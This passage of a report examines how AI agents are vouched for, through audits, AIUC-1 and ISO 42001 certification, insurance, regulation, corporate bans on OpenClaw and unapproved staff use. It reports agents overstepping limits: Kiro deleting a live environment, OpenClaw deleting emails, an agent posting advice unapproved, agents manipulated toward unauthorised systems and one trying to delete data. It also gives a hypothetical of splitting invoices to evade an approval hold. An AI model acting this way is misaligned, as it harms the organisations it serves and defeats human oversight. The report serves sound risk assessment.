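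Anthropic's reply is correct, since its own staff are the first selected users of every model and Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared while they were using it. The reply also weakens the case for selective release as a safety measure, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still run a dangerous agent. The employees' doubts deserve weight because they have seen these models at work, but outsiders haven't, so they can't check whether the doubts are justified.

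Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a remedy the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry getting its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example through rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

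Sacks has reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes the rules for its own market. But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's training, which is a lot to give up for protection from competitors. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the companies could choose their evaluators and limit what the evaluators see. METR's investigation shows how this could happen. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff, but the initial agreement lasted eight weeks, and METR could extend it only with Anthropic's consent. Evaluators would be more independent if the government appointed them, and if they could stay as long as they needed and publish without the company's approval.

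## Auditors, insurers and boards: who will vouch for an AI agent

Amodei's evaluators would examine the companies that develop AI models. Most companies only use these models, and they need someone to vouch for the particular agent they have connected to their customers or their bank account. An auditor can do this by testing the agent's controls, and an insurer can do it by agreeing to pay for the agent's mistakes. But the board still decides what the agent may do and is accountable for the result.

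### How an auditor tests one rule

An auditor first checks whether a control would work if the company operated it as intended. The auditor then samples records from a period, often several months, to see whether the control did work.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers but requires a person to approve any payment above $1,000. The auditor first finds out what enforces the rule. If it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the design is inadequate, as it was for Jason Lemkin's code freeze. In a better design, the payment software holds any payment above $1,000 until an authorised manager approves it. The auditor tries to get a payment of $1,001 past the hold and looks for ways around it. For example, an agent might split an $1,800 invoice into two payments of $900, so the limit should apply to the whole invoice.

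These tests show that the hold works on the day of the audit. To find out whether it worked before then, the auditor needs the log. For one payment of $4,800, it might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Payment agent 3 requests $4,800 for supplier 217 |
| 10:02:11 | Limit check | Above $1,000, held for approval |
| 10:31:40 | Approval | Finance manager approves $4,800 for supplier 217 |
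| 10:31:42 | Payment | Bank confirms $4,800 to supplier 217 |

The auditor takes the list of large payments from the bank's statements, because a payment that bypassed the hold may also be missing from the log. Say there were 400 in six months. The auditor picks 40 at random and traces each back to its approval. For 38, the right manager approved the right amount before the money left. For the other two, the approval came a day after the payment, because the manager had turned off the hold one weekend to get urgent invoices paid.

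The auditor would find that the company had designed the control well but had not operated it effectively throughout the period, with two exceptions in a sample of 40. Both invoices were genuine and the company lost nothing, but anyone who can turn off the hold for an urgent invoice could do the same for a fraudulent one. The company should restrict who can change the setting, and the auditor should then test a later period.

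Even if all 40 sampled payments had been in order, as many as 27 of the 400 could still have lacked approval, at 95% confidence. Because these records are digital, the auditor can have a program compare all 400 payments with the approval records and use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the manager opened the invoices. Thirty approvals in two minutes would pass the program's check, but they would suggest approval fatigue.

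### Records that must already exist

Auditors can sample an agent's records only if the company has kept them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies and insures agents, lists the necessary records in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial body in July 2026. They include the agent's inputs and outputs, the material it retrieved, and each use of a tool, with its details and result. They also include the identity and permissions the agent used, the outcome of each automatic check, any human approval or override, and the consequences. The company should also keep a history of its settings, because without one the auditor may never learn that a hold was switched off for a weekend.

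Each agent needs its own identity, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Amazon's Kiro worked under its engineer's credentials, and a log that records only the credentials can't show whether the engineer or the agent deleted something.

AIUC advises against treating the agent's written reasoning as an authoritative record, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The cases so far support this. Replit's agent was wrong about the backups, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation based on what Claude had written. A record of the command and its result is much better evidence.

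### What two certificates cover

A company can pay for an audit against its own rules or a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, applies to particular agents.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | An identified agent and its controls |
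| Tests | A review of documents and design, then of how the system works in practice | A review of controls, plus attempts to make the agent misbehave |
| Renewal | Every three years, with a shorter audit each year | Every year, with new technical tests each quarter |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Certified firms | AWS, Anthropic, KPMG | UiPath, Intercom, ElevenLabs |

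The description of the ISO procedure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The yearly audits recheck only a sample of the controls, according to the Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The information on certified firms comes from the *ISO/IEC 42001* and *AIUC-1* entries in AI Era, an unofficial wiki.

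AWS was among more than 100 organisations that obtained the ISO 42001 certificate within 18 months of the standard's publication in December 2023. It therefore presumably held the certificate when Kiro deleted a live environment two years after publication. The deletion doesn't show that the auditors were wrong, because they may never have looked at Kiro. The audit firm Linford & Co explains in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that the certificate does not endorse any particular AI system.

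AIUC-1 is more informative about an individual agent, but it would not guarantee the payment rule in the example. Under the July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to its response, a company "should" have transaction caps and "may" have human approval for sensitive actions. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a page in a third-party copy of the standard, labels the "should" items core and the "may" items supplemental. Tamper-evident logs and a full record of the agent's steps, including approvals, are also "may" items. A company could therefore be certified without some of the records the auditor in the example relied on.

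Neither certificate establishes how often an agent fails, and an ISO auditor doesn't need to measure that. The AIUC-1 tests come closer. They covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to a UiPath announcement quoted by AI Era. If an agent passed 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.15%, but only for scenarios like those. Testers choose difficult cases on purpose, so their results don't give the error rate in ordinary work. A buyer should ask for both the number of failures in the tests and the agent's track record on the task it will do.

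### Whether paperwork replaces testing

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and on harm to society.

The July text partly supports him. For the risk that criminals use the agent for cyberattacks, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. The criticism is weaker on safety, because three requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Still, typical evidence for logging is a screenshot of the configuration, according to myctrl.tools. In the payment example, a screenshot taken on Monday would have shown that the hold was turned on, but not what had happened over the weekend.

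Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says an auditor must review live code, configuration and logs, and the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. This is a good answer to the charge that AIUC-1 is only paperwork, but it doesn't address who runs the tests.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) stresses that Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, only assesses and never advises. But it says AIUC's own team helps the vendor find and fix weaknesses before running the technical tests. AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings.

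AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is true only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification, so the failure of a certified but uninsured agent would do some damage to AIUC's reputation but would not lead to an insurance claim. AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and it warned in its response that reliance on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". It could reduce its conflict of interest by leaving the technical tests to firms that neither sell the insurance nor help vendors prepare.

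Rohan Sharma makes a broader objection in the World Economic Forum article *From systems of record to systems of trust*, where he compares auditing an autonomous agent after it has acted to studying a bullet's path once it has hit the wall. He is right that an audit can't undo an irreversible action. But the audit in the example is still useful, because the auditor examines past payments to learn whether the hold will stop the next bad one.

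### Insurers offer cover and exclude it

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard, audits, and liability cover for agents' failures (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, whose voice agents handle customer support and sales. The policy covers hallucinations that cause financial loss, data leaks, and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

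Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, argues that a company's head of risk must approve or reject an agent with little data, while an insurer can learn from failures at many companies. This is an advantage if the insurer has enough clients and they report their failures. Kvist told Fortune (July 2025) that AIUC would track where agents go wrong, and that insurers can often require clients to take precautions.

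Other insurers were excluding AI from their policies at the same time. According to Carrier Management (2026), Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for three kinds of policy: those covering directors and officers sued over their decisions, those covering errors in professional services, and those covering people who manage funds such as pensions.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, added an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) expects that many insurers may adopt it. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* says that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger such exclusions.

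Berkley's exclusion matters more for most office agents. An agent that pays the wrong supplier or gives bad advice causes a purely financial loss, which general liability policies mostly don't cover, so the client would look to a policy for professional errors. Cyber insurance might also help, since Jones Day says it may still cover some losses from interrupted business. A company should compare the agent's likely mistakes with each of its policies before allowing the agent to do more.

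Insurers have good reason to be careful, because failures of AI agents may not be independent. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims. But if all of them use the same model, one bad update could produce hundreds of claims in a week, more than premiums based on ten claims a year would cover.

The exclusions may be temporary. Fenwick compares them with insurers' treatment of cyber risk. Ordinary policies at first covered it without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it and later sold separate cyber policies. One expert quoted in Carrier Management thinks some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, and expects policyholders to influence the outcome when they negotiate renewals.

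An insurance policy is stronger evidence than a certificate in one respect, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the agent. But it doesn't prove that failures are rare, since an insurer can profit from covering an agent that fails every week if each failure is cheap and the premium is high enough. The policy's limit, price and exclusions are more informative than its existence.

### A certificate does not widen a permission by itself

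ElevenLabs is the clearest example of a certificate with a practical result. The company said that certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Its co-founder, Mati Staniszewski, said this would help customers deploy its agents at scale. However, the documented result is insurance, not wider permissions for the agents. To show that an audit had widened an agent's permissions, a company would have to publish what the agent could do without approval before and after the audit, and which finding justified the change.

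An auditor tests an agent under the permissions it has at the time, so a certificate does not by itself support widening them. AIUC lists a new model, a new tool, greater transaction authority and a different approval threshold among the changes that should prompt a new assessment. A certificate for an agent that can pay $1,000 on its own therefore supports that limit, and the company needs new evidence before raising it to $5,000.

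Since June 2026, companies on the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The mark makes certified companies easier to find, but a buyer still has to check which agent, version and tools the audit covered, and these details are easy to miss.

### What a board should see first

A board that hires an auditor and buys insurance is still responsible for what the agent does. AIUC likewise tells financial firms that its own assurance product neither guarantees safety nor transfers accountability. Sharma wants boards to require human approval at defined points for high-stakes actions and to name an executive who answers for each agent. He also advises directors to check whether their own liability insurance covers an agent's negligence, a pressing question given Berkley's exclusion.

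Before widening an agent's permissions, the board should see a short account of which system the reviewers tested, in which operating domain, what they found, and which risks remain. AIUC recommends such a document for high-risk uses, and recommends that it also name the person who decides and list the changes that would require a new review. The reviewers should not be the people who built or run the agent. The board could also reasonably ask for the agent's track record and the likely harm from mistakes.

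Suppose that 300 of the payment agent's 400 held payments were between $1,000 and $5,000, and that managers stopped three of them because the agent had made an error. If the company raises the limit to $5,000, about three erroneous payments will go out every six months. At an average of $2,500, they would cost $7,500 if the company recovered nothing. With only three errors in the record, the true error rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would cost about $19,000. Managers who spend ten minutes on each approval would save 50 hours over the same six months.

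A board can use this calculation, but it leaves out fraud. A criminal who learns of the new limit can send repeated false invoices for $4,900. The board should therefore set a daily cap and ask how quickly staff can stop the agent and recover the money. It should also ask whether anyone has planted false invoices to test the managers, since the three errors in 300 may be only the ones they noticed.

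Some failures would not show up in these records. Sharma gives the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates such low prices that an essential supplier collapses. Every contract could be within the agent's limits and every log entry in order, because the fault lies in the goal. He suggests a drill in which managers defend one of the agent's important decisions as if they were in court. If they can't trace the decision to a goal that a person set, he would stop the system. The drill would take few resources and would test both the records and the managers' understanding.

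### A bank and its supervisors

Banks have more experience with such limits than most companies, because they already restrict how much each employee may approve. In its response to the consultation that AIUC also answered, JPMorgan Chase says it is adapting its governance to trace each action to an agent, give each agent an identity and only the access it needs, and refer riskier actions to a higher authority. Its plans also include continuous testing, automatic cut-offs, a human override, and clear human accountability.

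These practices would cover most of the failures described so far, but the list includes no results. An outsider would need to know how many actions the bank's agents took, how many went wrong, and how often somebody used the override.

The consultation came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and supervise riskier uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB strengthened this part after its June draft. It also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans".

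That deletion was sensible, because Amazon had run into trouble by giving its agent an employee's access. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the guidance in which a large life insurer found, during testing, that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before the agents could do any damage, which is a good reason to test an agent as well as read its documentation.

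The guidance consists of 12 voluntary practices, and the FSB can't fine a bank for ignoring them. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expected the June draft to influence national supervisors. A bank will have to take the practices seriously if its own supervisor adopts them.

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, has gone into more detail. It proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025, and Hogan Lovells described them as still pending after the consultation closed in January. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that MAS and a group of companies published a white paper on safeguards for agents in July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, the proposed framework covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human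 oversight begins, and what the firm records about important decisions. An auditor would need these records to test the payment rule.

### Three state laws

Some American states now require large developers of the most advanced AI models to produce evidence, whether or not a customer asks for it. These laws do not cover every company that uses an agent.

| Law | Main evidence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
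| California's SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, and published safety frameworks | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and published safety frameworks | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which matters because a developer's employees may be the only people who know that a report is incomplete. A short deadline can't ensure that a report is complete, as Cruise's first federal crash report showed.

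Illinois's audit requirement could be the most useful of these duties because the evidence won't come only from the company being evaluated, as it did with Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah and mostly did with Mythos. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require such audits. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors test the developer's controls or only read its descriptions of them.

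An insurer or a bank's board could use these reports and audits to judge the model behind an agent. They would still have to examine the agent itself, because the model developer's auditor won't know if, for example, a manager at one of the developer's customers turned off the agent's payment hold for a weekend.

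## Stalled pilots, bans and unapproved use

Many organisations never get as far as asking a board to widen an agent's permissions. Their trials drag on without leading to full use, they ban agents, or their staff use agents without approval. One of these outcomes can lead to another, and each makes it harder to collect the evidence that would justify permission.

### Trials that never reach full use

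Most organisations that try agents have not yet put them into production, meaning full use in real work. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* found that 38% of organisations were piloting agents and 11% had them in production, according to Novelis' *The Agent Adoption Gap* (2026). The news site Forkast reports two surveys. In a survey of chief information officers by the research firm Gartner, 17% had deployed agents and over 60% planned to within two years. In a Cisco survey of its large customers, 85% were experimenting with agents and 5% had them in production.

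These figures show how few organisations have finished, but not how many are stuck. A company that began its pilot last month counts the same as one whose pilot has made no progress for two years. In another survey, which covered all kinds of AI, Deloitte asked the more useful question of how many pilots had moved into production. Only 25% of respondents had moved 40% or more of theirs, though 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The 25% is the better guide because people who run pilots tend to be optimistic about them.

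In 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away, and later figures conflict. Forkast reports that 88% of agent pilots never reach production, a finding it attributes to Anaconda and Forrester. In a survey by Jitterbit, which sells automation software, only 2.5% of organisations that had begun using AI reported a failed project or a negative return.

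Both figures could be true. A company that tries eight cheap experiments, drops seven and is pleased with the eighth has abandoned 88% of its pilots, but may not think any of them failed. Neither figure tests Gartner's forecast, which would require following a set of projects from their start until each one succeeds or ends.

A pilot can stall because nobody decided beforehand what evidence would end it. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to prepare a supplier payment, and an agent does it almost instantly, but a manager needs five minutes to check the result. If the manager checks every payment, the company saves one minute per payment. If the manager checks only one in ten, it saves an average of five and a half. But if the company never decided how many correct payments would justify the lighter check, the manager may keep checking every payment until someone cancels the pilot for saving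 too little. Doctronic knows that the first stage of its pilot in Utah requires 250 patients, though that threshold has its faults.

### South Korea's bans on OpenClaw

In early February 2026, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted their employees' use of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Kakao's restriction covered its internal network and work devices, according to Financial News (2026). The last particular AI tool that Korean companies had announced a ban on was the Chinese model DeepSeek, a year earlier.

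Naver and Kakao promote themselves as AI companies, so they were hardly hostile to the technology. Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* attributes the bans to a judgement that existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal data. Cisco had warned that such an agent could leak data in ways that ordinary security software struggles to detect. The agent receives instructions as plain text, which this software does not recognise as commands. Users could also install add-ons, called skills, without checking them for malicious code, and basic security in OpenClaw was largely optional.

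The companies therefore lacked control more than they lacked a track record. A month of good results would not have reassured them, because the results would have looked just as good if there had been a leak that nobody could detect.

Later reports supported their caution. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described research showing that many users had exposed OpenClaw's administrative web page to the internet. That month, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Requiring reports was better than a ban alone because it could show how far the agent had already spread, as long as people did not expect to be punished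 for coming forward. Several local governments, however, had been promoting OpenClaw, Reuters reported.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told staff to avoid running OpenClaw-style tools in core production environments. It also gave them a substitute, ByteClaw, which manages employees' logins and permissions centrally, according to TechNode (2026).

Kakao has since connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its public platform for linking AI systems to outside tools. Customers can now let OpenClaw use their Kakao calendar, maps and other services. They connect it with a token that expires after ten minutes and can disconnect it immediately in the settings, DigitalToday reports. Kakao does not appear to have lifted the ban for its own staff.

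The two policies are consistent. Kakao decides which of its services the agent can reach on PlayMCP, and customers mainly risk their own data. An agent on an employee's computer could reach whatever the employee could, including other people's data. To lift the staff ban, Kakao would need similar limits inside the company and a test showing its security team could detect a leak.

There is no good survey of how common such bans are. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, says that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and that organisations want stronger common standards for security and governance. The post gives no figures and introduces a product meant to solve this problem. But developers rarely say publicly that most potential customers forbid their software, so the claim is probably roughly right.

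### How Samsung lifted a ban

Samsung Electronics banned employees from using ChatGPT and similar chatbots in 2023, about a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information to one. It threatened offenders with dismissal but later described the ban as temporary, according to Fortune (2023). Samsung eventually reversed the ban, which concerned chatbots rather than agents.

The ban lasted about three years. In June 2026 Samsung's consumer-electronics division gave its staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. It chose them after about 2,500 employees tested how well various services worked in a pilot, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Only employees who had completed training could use them, DigitalToday reports. The business version of ChatGPT includes controls for data protection and user access,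 according to AI News.

The pilot showed which services were useful, but Samsung had banned them because of a leak. The training and the business version addressed that problem, but Samsung has not published evidence that they work. It could easily have tested the training by giving trained and untrained employees a fake confidential file and counting how many in each group uploaded it. Samsung's chairman had called for AI throughout the business in his New Year's address, so pressure to keep up with competitors may have mattered as much as any new evidence of safety.

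### Use that nobody records

Employees often use AI without approval, but estimates of how often depend heavily on the question asked. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers one by Resume Now, a careers website. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) uses a survey of organisations that the data-management company AvePoint paid for.

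| Who paid | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | Office professionals | 66% had used AI tools for work that they thought were not permitted |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees | 76% had used AI tools for work that they had found themselves |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Up to a third used AI without the IT department's oversight |
| AvePoint | Organisations | 21.1% could not account for unapproved agent activity |

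PagerDuty's figure combines people who broke the rules once with people who break them daily. Resume Now's figure includes people who broke no rule, since 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. PagerDuty, Lenovo and AvePoint also sell technology to the companies they are warning.

Only AvePoint's 21.1% is about agents, and it measures what organisations can see, not how many employees use agents. The share of organisations that could not tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools of any kind rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Part of that rise may reflect greater honesty, because a company that has never checked for unapproved use can easily believe it has none.

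A ban can leave a company able to see even less of how its employees use agents. In a survey of American desk workers with degrees who already used AI at work, 28% said they would use it even if their employer banned it, according to Security Magazine. Suppose 200 employees each give an agent ten tasks a day on company computers, which log all 2,000 tasks. If the company bans the agent and 28% of them (56 people) continue on their own laptops, the agent still does 560 tasks a day. The company's log records none of them, so *n* in the rule of three stops growing.

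Managers will still hear about some failures, mainly those too serious to hide, but they cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of tasks. They also lose the chance to learn from smaller incidents. Yue could post about her lost emails because she had done nothing forbidden, but an employee who lost a customer's emails to a banned agent could not report the loss without admitting to having used it.

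Restrictions can also come after people have started using a tool. An employee's upload of sensitive information led to Samsung's ban, and the warnings in China came after companies and consumers had begun experimenting with OpenClaw. A stalled pilot can also lead to unapproved use, because staff who found an agent useful may continue with a personal account when the trial ends.

Some unapproved use has causes other than bans or distrust. In a 2025 survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Among employees who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct managers knew. Companies like theirs may need better tools or clearer rules more than stricter enforcement. Lee, a reporter for DigitalToday, writes that 72% of PagerDuty's respondents at companies with at least 1,500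 employees reported forbidden use, compared with 60% at smaller companies. This may be because larger companies have more rules.

### Distrust, or a poor product

An agent may also fail to reach full use because it makes too many mistakes, costs too much or has no clear purpose. Of the three reasons in Gartner's forecast, only one, inadequate risk controls, is directly about trust. The other two are rising costs and unclear value.

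Surveys do not separate these explanations well. In *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* by DataRobot, which sells AI software, 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries named security, infrastructure, cost, dependence on one vendor, and governance as difficulties with agents. The survey also found that 94% of organisations had operational problems after deploying agents, but problems this common can't explain why some projects end and others continue.

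The reasons also overlap. In the supplier-payment example, the manager who cancels the pilot could honestly tell a survey that it saved too little money, although better evidence might have allowed lighter checks and made it worthwhile. Conversely, a manager might cancel an agent as "too risky" when the problem is that it doesn't work, for example because it gets one payment in ten wrong.

To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record the agent's error rate, running costs and review time before cancelling the project. It could then work out whether the agent would have paid for itself with lighter review, and whether its errors were rare enough to allow that. A company with many pilots could also give better controls to a randomly chosen half of them and see whether more of those reached full use than the rest.

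Lack of trust is a good explanation for the bans on OpenClaw. The companies that banned it objected to what it could access and how little of that they could see. Price was not the obstacle, because the software is open source, and Kakao thought it useful enough to connect to its own services. Unapproved use is also evidence that these tools are useful, because few people would risk their jobs for a useless one, though most of the survey figures cover AI in general. Lack of trust may also explain many stalled pilots, but the 2026 surveys do not establish how many.

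### When refusal is the right decision

A company can be right to refuse an agent that would probably do no harm. Suppose the agent would save 500 employees an hour each a week, worth $25,000 a week, but a leak of confidential data would cost $5 million. The savings would outweigh the risk only if the chance of a leak was below 0.5% a week. At 20,000 tasks a week, that is less than one leak in four million tasks. By the rule of three, the company would need 12 million tasks without a leak to establish this, which would take more than eleven years.

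Better controls could change the decision much sooner. If the agent ran on a separate computer with no confidential data, and its worst mistake cost $50,000, it would be worth using as long as such mistakes happened no more than once every two weeks. The company should therefore refuse the wide permission and consider a narrow one.

Lin describes a version of OpenClaw that would make it easier to grant narrow permissions, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, isolated environments and detailed permission settings. Red Hat and OpenAI are piloting it. The public evidence for it so far includes an enthusiastic account from an OpenAI employee whose agent fixes code and merges the changes. A company with a ban should wait for the results of serious attempts to break through those boundaries before lifting it.

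Waiting also lets a cautious company learn from other people's accidents. A company that presses staff to use agents before the controls are ready, as Amazon may have done with its coding tools, has those accidents itself. But a ban is much less attractive if many employees ignore it. If 28% of users carry on, the company loses 72% of the benefit, and the remaining use has fewer safeguards than before.

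A company that bans an agent should therefore offer a safer substitute, as ByteDance did, and state what evidence it would need to lift the ban. It should also test the substitute as strictly as the agent it replaces. In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Another employee reportedly followed the advice, giving staff access to sensitive company and customer information.
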